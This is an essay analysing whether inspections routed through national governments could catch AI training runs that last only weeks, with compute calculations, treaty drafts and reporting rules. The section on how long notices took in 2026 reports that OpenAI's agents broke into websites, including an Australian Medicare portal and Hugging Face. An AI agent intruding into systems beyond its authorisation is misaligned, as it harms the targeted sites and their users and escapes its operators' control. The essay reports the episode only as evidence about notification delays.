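# Can inspections routed through national governments catch AI training runs that last only weeks?

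## What state-routed verification is and what it means to detect a training run in time

An international agreement could limit how much computing anyone may use to train a single AI system. For such a limit to mean much, each country would need a way to check that the others comply. The usual model is arms control, in which an international inspectorate sends people to look at sites but deals with governments rather than with the companies in those countries. This arrangement is state-routed verification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, industry declarations, inspection notices and access to plants all pass through a national authority, the government office that deals with the inspectorate on behalf of a state and its firms.

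The dispute is about whether state routing is fast enough for AI. A chemical plant stays in place for years, but a training run may finish in weeks, and an inspectorate that has to go through governments may itself need weeks to reach a finding. Inspectors could follow every rule and still arrive after the model exists. In War on the Rocks in August 2026, Mark Daley sketched a monitoring agreement between the United States and China and listed the questions its designers would have to ask, the last of which is "whether detection would come soon enough to be useful". Little published work takes that question much further.

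As of December 2026, no AI treaty with inspections is in force, so the question is about proposed designs. The closest thing to a treaty negotiation concerns autonomous weapons rather than training, and it ended in November with an agreement to talk for two more years but no commitment to binding limits (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The dialogue and incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September have no verification mechanism (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). A France-led safety declaration of late 2026 is voluntary (Global News, *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). The available verification mechanisms also vary in maturity and need more research and testing, according to *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih,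 Song and colleagues, 2026).

Concrete treaty language exists only in drafts. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full agreement with commentary, though they concede that the political will for it does not exist yet.

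### Training runs, weights and thresholds

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training starts with weights that do nothing useful and repeatedly adjusts them using huge quantities of data until the model performs well. A training run is one continuous computing job, or a linked series of jobs, that produces or substantially improves a model this way. Scher and colleagues count later rounds of improvement ("post-training") as well as the first long round ("pre-training"), because otherwise a developer could improve an existing model at great scale and claim never to have trained anything.

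A model's weights remain after the training run ends, and whoever holds the file can copy it to other machines and use the model there. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights partway through training, so that a crash does not destroy all their progress. If someone interrupts a run three-quarters of the way through, the owner still has a partly trained model and may be able to resume the work at another site. This is a large part of why timing matters. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would have to control the use of the model as well as its creation.

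Nobody can reliably tell before training what a model will be able to do, so proposals limit something easier to count. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total used in a run measures its size. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its earlier verification research calls this total "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a run must be declared, monitored or forbidden. The MIRI draft has two main ones. Runs above 10^22 FLOP need advance reporting and approval, and runs above 10^24 are illegal. (There is a separate ban, at 10^23, on post-training of models that already exist.)

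Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in 7.3 days and the upper one in two years. Extrapolating from the same assumptions (these figures are not in the draft), 1,000 chips would reach the upper threshold in about 12 days and 10,000 in a little over one day. Real clusters lose some efficiency as they grow, so a violator would need somewhat longer. Still, a threshold that looks strict can leave inspectors very little time if the violator has many chips.

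### The chain, link by link

The firm is the first to know about its training run, and under a state-routed agreement, national law obliges it to tell its own government. This reporting step is currently weak. According to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* (2026), a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, no US federal law requires AI developers to report even safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, while in China several ministries and agencies share oversight.

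The national authority then passes the declaration on. In the MIRI draft, each government reports every run above the lower threshold, including those of private companies, before the run begins. It also provides the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Nuclear safeguards have a similar national layer. According to the 2001 edition of the *Safeguards Glossary* from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a state under comprehensive safeguards must maintain an accounting system for its nuclear material and use it to report to the agency.

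The inspectorate, third in line, compares what it has received with whatever else it knows. A problem arises when the two do not match, or when something points to a run that nobody declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible sources of such hints, including security features on the chips, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and other countries' intelligence services. These hints fall short of proof, so someone usually has to inspect the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection can often substitute for technical methods that are not yet feasible. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely heavily on in-person inspections.

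The inspectorate sends notice to the state rather than going directly to the firm. If one member suspects a violation on another member's territory, it can ask for a challenge inspection, and other governments may have a say in whether that goes ahead. In the MIRI draft, which follows the Chemical Weapons Convention here, an Executive Council approves challenge inspections. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. That article, read alone, would let either country block an inspection of itself.

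Inspectors then need access to the site. The draft suggests that they should be able to reach any large chip cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, but getting there is easier than agreeing on what they may see. Under managed access, the host and the inspectors negotiate this on the spot so that the host can protect unrelated secrets. Daley notes in War on the Rocks that the same cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs, and that a monitor checking one training run could also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing power. A government with nothing to hide about training may therefore still have good reasons to negotiate over what inspectors see.

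After an inspection, the inspectorate has to turn its inspectors' observations into a finding, and governments then have to decide how to respond. In the nuclear case, the IAEA's Director General reports non-compliance to the Board of Governors, which calls on the state to remedy it and informs the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The host government has to switch off the computers itself, willingly or under pressure, because no one else in this process can do so on its territory.

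### Adding up the time

Detection time is the time from the start of a violation to the point at which the inspectorate can establish it. For a state-routed system it is a sum:

*detection time = suspicion or declaration + notice + access + inspection + finding*

Governments then need time to respond. The system works, in the sense that matters for a ban, only if

*detection time + response time < time available.*

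The steps mostly run one after another, so a delay in any of them delays the later ones. Negotiators can write deadlines for notice or access into a treaty, as they did for chemical weapons, but they cannot set a deadline for suspicion to arise, since a whistleblower may come forward on the second day or never. An honest declaration removes this wait because the inspectorate hears of the run before it starts, so the hard cases are undeclared runs.

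The time available to detect a violation depends partly on when the violation begins. If the only rule were a cap at 10^24 FLOP, a run headed far past the cap would look legal on its first day. Requiring runs to be declared at a much lower threshold helps a lot, because a run headed for 10^24 FLOP passes 10^22 after one percent of its work. Scher and colleagues go further and require every cluster larger than sixteen H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility. Under that rule, a secret data center violates the agreement from the moment someone assembles it, possibly long before any training, so inspectors may have months to find the building instead of weeks to detect the run. The rule gives them no such head start when a declared data center secretly runs a forbidden job.

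The deadline for detecting a run depends on what the agreement is for. A ban requires stopping the run before its weights become dangerous, which could be well before the scheduled finish. Daley's hypothetical agreement aims only to warn each side of what the other is building. Under that agreement, finding out a week after the run ends would still be a failure, but a less complete one, because the rival would at least know what it faced.

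The time available to detect a training run also shrinks from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes thirty days one year would take ten the next on the same hardware.

### Where "timely detection" comes from

The phrase "timely detection" comes from nuclear inspectors, who faced this problem decades ago. The technical objective of the standard safeguards agreement is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", along with deterrence through the risk of early detection. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The IAEA bases its standard for timeliness on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn stolen or diverted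 material into the metal components of a weapon. The 2001 *Glossary* sets the target for detection at approximately the same length.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
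| Uranium enriched below 20 percent; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

These goals apply to states where the agency has not yet concluded that undeclared nuclear activity is absent; elsewhere it may accept longer ones. Even so, a state with plutonium metal (the top row) could finish its components in ten days, and the one-month goal would allow detection to come nearly three weeks later, so "approximately" is used loosely. The IAEA uses the goals to set how often inspectors visit known facilities, so the visits do not have to wait for a suspicion.

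In 2001 detection time meant the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which is the left-hand side of the inequality above. In the 2022 edition the IAEA instead defines it as an estimate of the time available for detection, which is the right-hand side. Comparing AI proposals with nuclear documents therefore requires knowing which meaning the writer is using.

The method carries over to AI reasonably well. The IAEA's conversion times assume that the violator's facilities all exist and that it has already tested the process. The equivalent assumption for AI is that the cluster is wired up, the data ready and the code debugged, which leaves at most the length of the run to detect it. The quantities are less certain for AI. Physicists know fairly well how much plutonium a bomb needs, but Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous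 capabilities, and they set their thresholds low for that reason.

### A cheating firm and a cheating state

Whether a slow chain defeats verification depends on who is hiding the run. If a company is hiding it from its own government, that government wants to find out and has police, courts and electricity records to draw on. Once it knows, it can cut the power the same afternoon. The MIRI draft requires a state that discovers an illegal run to halt it as well as report it, so the halt does not wait for a challenge inspection or a council vote. Stopping the run in time therefore depends on how quickly the government acts. A slow inspectorate would leave other countries less confident but may not affect whether the run stops. Companies are probably also easier to police than states. MIRI observes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial and less willing to break laws, so some methods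 built for checking on states would be overkill for them.

If the government itself is behind the run, the national authority works for the violator. It will not submit a truthful declaration, and the notice of inspection goes to the people with most reason to stall, who then also know that somebody suspects them. They can draw out every negotiation over access for as long as the rules permit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that bringing chips into declared facilities may give too little assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own count, and they fall back on intelligence gathering and challenge inspections. The response also takes longer because nobody with authority over the building wants to turn the machines off.

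Nuclear practice treats the two problems separately. States are responsible for guarding material against thieves, and international safeguards check on the states. The IAEA also treats a refusal or restriction of access as an anomaly in itself. But an anomaly only opens an inquiry, which may be acceptable to a violator who needs just three more weeks.

Some governments fall in between, suspecting that a favored company is over the limit but preferring not to look. For timing purposes, they belong with the cheating state, because they have the power to stop the run that afternoon but don't use it.

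## How long a frontier training run lasts

When a declared data center secretly runs a forbidden job, the time available for detection is at most the length of the training run. That length depends on how much work there is and how fast the cluster gets through it:

*duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)*

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the same relation, solved for total FLOP, so that firms can check whether a model falls under the stricter rules of the EU's AI Act. The last term accounts for the fact that chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Its value is hard to know from outside. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of several thousand AI models, had estimates of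 it for only 22 of them in one analysis.

### Two worked runs

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 73 days on 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 15 days on one million. That is somewhat larger than the 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI lists for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Each H100 has a peak of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. Assuming both clusters achieve 40 percent of their peak, the smaller one performs about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second and finishes in 6.3 million seconds.

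Both runs are hypothetical, and the 40 percent figure is an assumption. At 30 percent, the first run would take about 97 days and the second about 19. At 50 percent, they would take about 58 and 12 days.

A million H100s would cost about $31 billion at the price Scher and colleagues use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts OpenAI's stock of computing hardware at over $15 billion, growing about 2.2 times a year, and at that pace it would pass $31 billion within a year. Using all of that hardware for one training run would be harder, because training is a long series of updates to the model's weights, and each update depends on the one before. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, describes training on 33 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in batches of at most 94.4 million, which means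 at least 350,000 updates in a row. To finish those in 15 days, a cluster would have to complete one every 3.7 seconds. Extra chips shorten a run only while they can still make each update faster, so Run B is better treated as a stress test than as a forecast.

The table shows how soon each run passes certain totals.

| Total reached | Run A (200,000 chips) | Run B (1 million chips) |
|---|---|---|
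| 10^22 FLOP | 2 minutes | 25 seconds |
| 10^24 FLOP | 3.5 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 35 hours | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15 days | 3 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (end) | 73 days | 15 days |

The first two rows are the main thresholds in the MIRI draft. The third is the threshold above which EU law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. Both runs cross the EU threshold after two percent of the work, so any duty triggered by crossing it begins near the start of the run.

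Crossing the threshold this early helps if the developer is honest, because nearly the whole run still lies ahead. But it leaves no time for an inspector to arrive between the start of the run and the crossing. The European Commission therefore asks developers to estimate the total computing power before a large run starts, reasoning that they have to plan the run and reserve that computing power anyway. If the notification period began only at the crossing, a firm that used all of the two weeks the EU allows would report Run B about eight hours before it ended.

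### Run lengths on record

Frontier training runs have so far lasted months rather than weeks. The six runs in Epoch AI's table that used more than 10^25 FLOP took between 89 and 104 days: Llama 3.1-405B took 89, Grok 3 took 90, Nemotron-4 340B took 92, GPT-4 took 95, Gemini 1.0 Ultra took 100 and Mistral Large took 104. Grok 3 used about thirty times as much computation as Mistral Large but finished in slightly less time. When developers wanted a bigger run, they seem to have added computing power rather than trained for longer.

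Thirteen runs in the same table used more than 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft would ban training. Their median length is also 90 days, but the range is much wider. Meta trained its video model Movie Gen in 14 days, ByteDance finished a production run on its MegaScale system in 21, and 01.AI trained Yi-Lightning in 30, while Falcon-180B took 180. So only a minority of the documented runs that such a ban would cover lasted weeks rather than months, and none of the very largest did.

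Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. I would give this trend limited weight because most of the growth came early. GPT-3 took 15 days in 2020 and PaLM took 64 days in 2022, while the largest runs from GPT-4 to Grok 3 all took about three months.

Epoch AI also expects training runs to stop getting longer. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argued that a very long run loses out to one that starts later with better chips and algorithms, and put the limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI has since lowered the limit to about nine months, with a range of six to fourteen, and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027. A later post, *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, tested the 2022 argument against past runs. Most of the proposed limits held, but the data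 did not support the underlying model of how researchers behave.

Even if the nine-month limit is right, it is only a maximum, and inspectors need to know how short a run can be. Commercial developers train for longer because they would rather wait than buy more chips. A government trying to finish before inspectors arrive would use more chips to shorten the run, and the economic argument doesn't rule that out.

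Very little of this evidence is recent. The latest entry in Epoch AI's table dates from July 2025. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 models with downloadable weights. Only two models met their standard for reporting the computation used in final training, and only two met the standard for development time. DeepSeek's overall disclosure score fell from 6 to 3 (out of 24) over successive releases. Neither source includes a closed model from 2026, so outsiders can only guess at the leading runs' chip counts, total FLOP and length.

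The training time of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model, an open model from 2026, can be roughly estimated. The European Commission approximates training computation as six times the number of parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) times the number of tokens. The model uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Counting only those 49 billion, its first long round of training comes to about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly ten times the cap in the MIRI draft. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 28 days for that, and 100,000 would need under three days. A cluster far smaller than Run A's can therefore train a model well over the cap in weeks.

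### Where a run begins and ends

All these figures treat a run as a single block of time, but developers train in stages that use different numbers of chips, and they may pause between stages. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a much smaller model, describes about 23 days of pretraining on up to 512 chips, a 20-hour stage that taught the model to handle long documents, and a further seven-day "mid-training" stage on only 64 chips. An inspector who arrived during mid-training would have found one-eighth as many chips in use as at the peak of pretraining.

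Reinforcement learning usually comes after these stages. The model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that succeed. This stage used to be small. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours on it for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75 percent of the pretraining computation. Ten thousand chips could do that in ten hours if the work divided perfectly among them. The share is probably rising. In experiments with very small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share of total computation for reinforcement learning grew from about 20 to about 28 percent as the models got larger. Those models are too small to give a reliable figure for frontier runs, but if a quarter of Run A's work were reinforcement learning, that stage alone would last about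 18 days.

Runs also take longer than the formula predicts when engineers have to repeat work after something goes wrong. DeepSeek's engineers at first handled sudden jumps in the model's error rate by going back to an earlier state and training again from there. Such repeated work often goes unrecorded. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists roughly 53,000 chip-hours for the stages that led to the released model, but leaves out tests, retries and discarded runs. The European Commission likewise excludes failed experiments from a model's official total, although they occupy the same chips and would look much the same to an inspector counting busy machines.

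The most awkward case for inspectors is further training of an existing model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters and its partners improved Qwen3.5-397B, a model with downloadable weights. The final run took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time, and the team never had more than 368 of Nvidia's B200 chips. The team says the result makes up as much as seven months of progress at the frontier, a claim that rests partly on tests of legal and tax work, the fields it was targeting. On the team's full set of tests, the average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5, but the coding score fell.

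The claim matters even if it is discounted. If all 368 chips had run for three weeks at 40 percent of peak, the total would have been about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is below the MIRI draft's general cap but above its separate limit for post-training, so the run could violate only the post-training limit. The EU sets a separate threshold for firms that modify someone else's model. According to the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, a firm takes on a developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, but much smaller amounts of training can change what a model can do.

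The European Commission treats everything the original developer does to a model, from the start of the large pretraining run onward, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A rule like this prevents a firm from splitting one big run into several small ones on paper. It helps less with timing inspections, because although the whole series may last half a year, the stage that turns a permitted model into a forbidden one may take only the last few days and may happen in another building.

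### When it is too late

The earliest deadline for detecting a run is the moment it crosses a threshold, and inspectors have no realistic chance of meeting that deadline for the runs above. It is also stricter than it needs to be, because the MIRI draft sets its thresholds low to leave a margin of safety. The faster the cluster, the sooner it uses up that margin. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have about 15 days to stop Run A and three days to stop Run B.

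That figure of 10^26 is only an illustration, and a checkpoint from the middle of a run is weaker than you would expect from its FLOP count. DeepSeek kept the learning rate (the size of its adjustments to the weights) high for most of the run and lowered it only near the end, when models tend to improve quickly. It also extended the model's context window in stages during training. A model stopped halfway has missed most of this, as well as any reinforcement learning.

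The finishing work is short, which makes inspection harder. In the Indic-language project, the closing phase of pretraining took about a fifth as many chip-hours as the broad phase before it. A developer who lost the main cluster halfway through could therefore finish a somewhat weaker model on fewer chips.

Moving the latest checkpoint to those chips would be easy. At one byte per parameter, the weights of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model take up about 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Inspectors would be very unlikely to notice a copy. If they had to detect the run before its weights could be copied, they would be too late once the first dangerous checkpoint was saved, whatever happened to the data center afterward.

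Under a ban, inspectors would have at most the full length of the run, 73 days or 15 days. The end of the run can be calculated, but the real deadline falls earlier, at an unknown point.

### Construction as early warning

Even when a training run is short, the preparation for it is long and hard to hide. Someone has to buy the chips, put up or convert a building and connect it to a great deal of electricity, which takes many months for a large cluster. Scher and colleagues would use this time to look for secret clusters through chip sales and power use, since a frontier run needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. If a government needs a year to build the cluster for Run B, inspectors have a year and 15 days to find it, so the short length of the run makes little difference.

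Inspectors may get even more notice of larger projects. Epoch AI estimates in its article on lead times that each tenfold increase in computing scale adds about a year to the time needed to build it.

But construction and training can overlap. Epoch AI believes that developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run already under way. Suppose a developer starts the 5 × 10^26 FLOP job on 200,000 chips and connects another 800,000 after 30 days. The job would finish on about day 39. Inspectors who had counted the chips on the first day would expect the run to last 73 days, so a visit timed for its end would come more than a month late.

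A more serious difficulty is that many clusters already exist and do lawful work. A company with a million chips that answer customers' questions could move a fifth of them to Run A without buying chips or building anything. Customers might notice slower service, or might not if the company had spare capacity. Electricity use is little help either, since Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from their power consumption when a state is trying to hide it. For these clusters, the warning from construction came years before the violation, when the cluster was being built for a legitimate business.

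Epoch AI's figures suggest that this kind of shift is normal. Its article on lead times says that a company's training runs could still grow about fivefold a year even if its total stock of chips grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* adds that runs can outgrow the total stock only by taking a larger fraction of it, which cannot continue forever. While that fraction can still rise, a company can train a much bigger model without building anything visible to satellites. Epoch AI also projects tens to hundreds of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, so large runs may become too common to attract attention where an agreement permits them with approval.

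Further training on the scale of Thomson involves almost no construction that inspectors could detect. It needs only a few hundred chips, which fit in a small part of an existing data center, and a developer can rent them.

Advance knowledge of a declared cluster still has some value, because an inspectorate that knows how many chips a site holds can work out the shortest time a run of a given size could take there. Even at 100 percent of peak, which nobody achieves, 200,000 H100s would need 29 days for 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The minimum drops to about 15 days if the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Inspectors could plan around a figure like that, but not around a cap of 10^24 FLOP at the same site, because the chips would reach it within hours.

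## How notice of a run reaches an international inspectorate

Inspectors who know how many chips a site holds can work out how short a training run there could be, but they also need to know that a run is coming. Under a state-routed agreement, the firm sends its declaration to the national authority, which passes it to the inspectors. The time left in the run when the declaration arrives depends on what triggers the duty to notify and how long each office may hold the declaration before passing it on, both of which negotiators can set.

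### When the duty to notify falls

The duty to give notice could begin as early as when the chips are installed. Under nuclear safeguards, states once had to give the IAEA design information about a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. In 1992 the agency's board changed the standard terms to require this information as soon as a state decides to build. A similar rule for AI would work as well for short runs as for long ones, because the notice would come before any run. But it would give no warning when a cluster built for lawful work later switched to a forbidden run.

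A duty to notify before each run covers that case, and the MIRI draft relies on it. Developers can usually comply, but plans change. A firm may extend a run that is going well, or connect more chips partway through and finish weeks ahead of the declared date. Advance notice therefore needs a second duty to report changes, with its own short deadline. Firms also have commercial reasons to dislike advance notice, because a start date and a chip count together reveal roughly when a new model will be ready.

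Requiring notice when a run crosses a compute threshold avoids arguments about intentions, because the developer's logs record when the total passed 10^25 FLOP and nobody has to prove what the firm was planning the month before. Runs A and B both cross that threshold early, so waiting for the trigger adds little delay. The remaining delay depends on how quickly the notice reaches the inspectorate.

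Notice given after a run provides exact figures without revealing plans, but it comes too late to help anyone stop the run. It could still serve an agreement like Daley's, in which each side mainly wants to know what the other has built, though each side would learn this late.

The table shows when the inspectorate would receive each kind of notice. On the slow route, the firm takes the two weeks that EU law allows, and the national authority takes another week. On the fast route, each takes one day. Both sets of delays are illustrative assumptions.

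| Duty falls | Run A, slow route | Run A, fast route | Run B, slow route | Run B, fast route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the start | 82 days before the end | 101 days before the end | 24 days before the end | 43 days before the end |
| On crossing 10^25 FLOP | 51 days before the end | 70 days before the end | 7 days after the end | 12 days before the end |
| At the end of the run | 21 days after the end | 2 days after the end | 21 days after the end | 2 days after the end |

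Run A (200,000 chips, 73 days) lasts long enough for a threshold trigger to work even when offices are slow. For Run B, the same trigger works fairly well on the fast route but is useless on the slow one. A month's advance notice works for both runs, even with slow offices. Inspectors would still need time to travel and gain access to the site, so 24 days would leave less time for inspection than the figure suggests.

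Notification as described here assumes that the developer tells the truth. If the developer doesn't, a notification rule is still useful because it makes failing to declare a run a violation in itself. The inspectorate then has to prove only that a reportable run took place without notice, which is much easier than establishing what the model can do.

### Duties that already exist

The closest existing rule is Article 52 of the EU AI Act. A developer whose model meets the 10^25 FLOP condition must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks begin either when the model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. Under the second starting point, a firm that decides on Run B two months ahead knows then that it will cross the threshold, so its notice is due about six weeks before training starts.

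Under this second starting point, a firm that decided the size of Run B just before training could lawfully wait until day 14 to give notice, with about 15 hours of the run left. Outsiders would also struggle to establish when a firm first knew how large its run would be without reading its internal messages.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act covers training, and firms notify the Commission directly instead of going through a national government. But the Commission regulates companies that sell into the EU market, which it can fine, and does not check on states. The act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, which is where a government would be most likely to put a run it wanted to hide.

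Two American state laws often mentioned alongside the EU act require developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours from when they learn of an incident. Neither law requires a firm to report the start of a training run, so a run without an incident could begin and end without a report under either.

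In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring firms to report every quarter on any training run above 10^26 FLOP, and any very large computing cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. Firms would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The six-month window would have helped catch short runs, but a firm that decided on Run B just after one quarterly report could have finished it before the next. President Trump revoked the underlying executive order in January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

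None of these rules requires a report to an international inspectorate. Nuclear accounting rules do, on a schedule suited to nuclear material. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state reports changes in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occurred, so the IAEA can learn of a change two months after it happens. If AI declarations followed that timetable, an inspectorate could learn of Run B more than six weeks after it ended.

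### How long notices took in 2026

OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some idea of how long a large AI company takes in practice to report an incident. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the company admitted that its agents, AI systems that carry out online tasks by themselves, had broken into several websites. One was an Australian government portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which an agent entered on June 18. OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

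Those 84 days consist of two delays. OpenAI did not know what its agent had done for the first 44 to 74 days, depending on when in August it found out, and it then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. In the other well-documented case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on July 11–13. The company traced the attack to them on July 20, a week after it ended. Run B would be half finished in that time.

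A training notice should avoid the first delay altogether, because a company knows when it is using a million chips for two weeks, whereas it may not notice an agent entering a website. The second delay is more relevant, because establishing the facts, consulting lawyers, and deciding whom to tell and how much would also hold up a training notice. Even here the comparison is loose, since a firm filling in a familiar form for a routine declaration has less reason to take its time over the wording than a firm admitting to a break-in.

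The incidents also don't show how a national authority would relay a message to an international body. OpenAI dealt directly with the Australian government, so no national authority had to receive a message, check it and forward it. In any case, two incidents at one company are weak evidence of how the industry behaves.

A reporting deadline achieves little when the clock starts at discovery. If OpenAI had learned of the Medicare intrusion on August 1 and had been under a 72-hour rule like New York's, the Australian government would have heard by August 4, day 47. The rule would have removed most of the delay between discovery and notification, but none of the delay before discovery. For training runs, this is an argument for starting the clock at a step the firm controls, such as reserving the chips, rather than when its compliance office finds out.

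### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have so far built even less than companies. The closest they have to an official route for AI warnings between rivals is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026. Shortly before the leaders met, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) described the American proposal as an alert system through which each country could flag incidents that threaten national security. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*), but the official statements still included the channel.

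The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. China's State Council published almost the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither sentence defines an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. A training run that is going well is not an incident in the ordinary sense of the word, so the channel as announced would not carry notice of one.

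VOA (2026), citing Reuters, also reported that in mid-November, more than seven weeks after the agreement, the mechanism was not yet operational and the two sides had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Direct contact may be fine for a crisis that a minister already knows about, but it is a poor way to handle routine declarations, which would be frequent and mostly unremarkable.

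US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue that the channel is part of, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but there was no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Afterward, Bessent stressed an understanding that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said that he and Xi both favored at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald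 Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

None of these accounts reports that the channel opened. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had scheduled the next round of their dialogue for November 27, so the leaders may have left the details to officials.

Even a working channel would not connect to an inspectorate, and it serves a sender who wants to be believed. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times also quotes, imagines AI agents from one country getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other, and asks how Washington or Beijing would show that no deliberate attack was under way. A government in that position would want to use the channel, unlike one that is hiding a training run.

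US Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley have proposed a bill that would direct the administration to negotiate with China over a direct hotline, incident reporting and verification of compliance, according to the news agency IANS. But the president said at the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported. For the next few years, a hotline between the two governments looks much more likely than an international body that receives declarations from both.

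### Making the state route faster

Of the possible reforms, declaring runs in advance would gain the most time, because notice would be sent earlier, while the others would only speed up its delivery. For Run B in the table above, 30 days' notice sent by the slow route reaches the inspectorate earlier than a threshold notice sent by the fast one. Advance declaration would also require little of governments, since their offices would not have to work faster.

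A second option is for the firm to send its declaration to the national authority and the inspectorate at the same time. This removes the authority's week from the slow route, but a firm could still take its full two weeks after the crossing and report Run B only hours before the end. The inspectorate can also compare its copy with the version the government forwards, and ask about any delay or any reduction in the number of chips. National law would have to permit firms to send such information abroad, and a government could still order a firm not to.

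Staffing matters because a short run can make a lot of progress while a declaration sits unread. If a declaration reaches a national authority at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody reads it until 9 a.m. on Monday, Run B performs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the meantime, nine times the EU threshold. A week-long public holiday would cover almost half the run.

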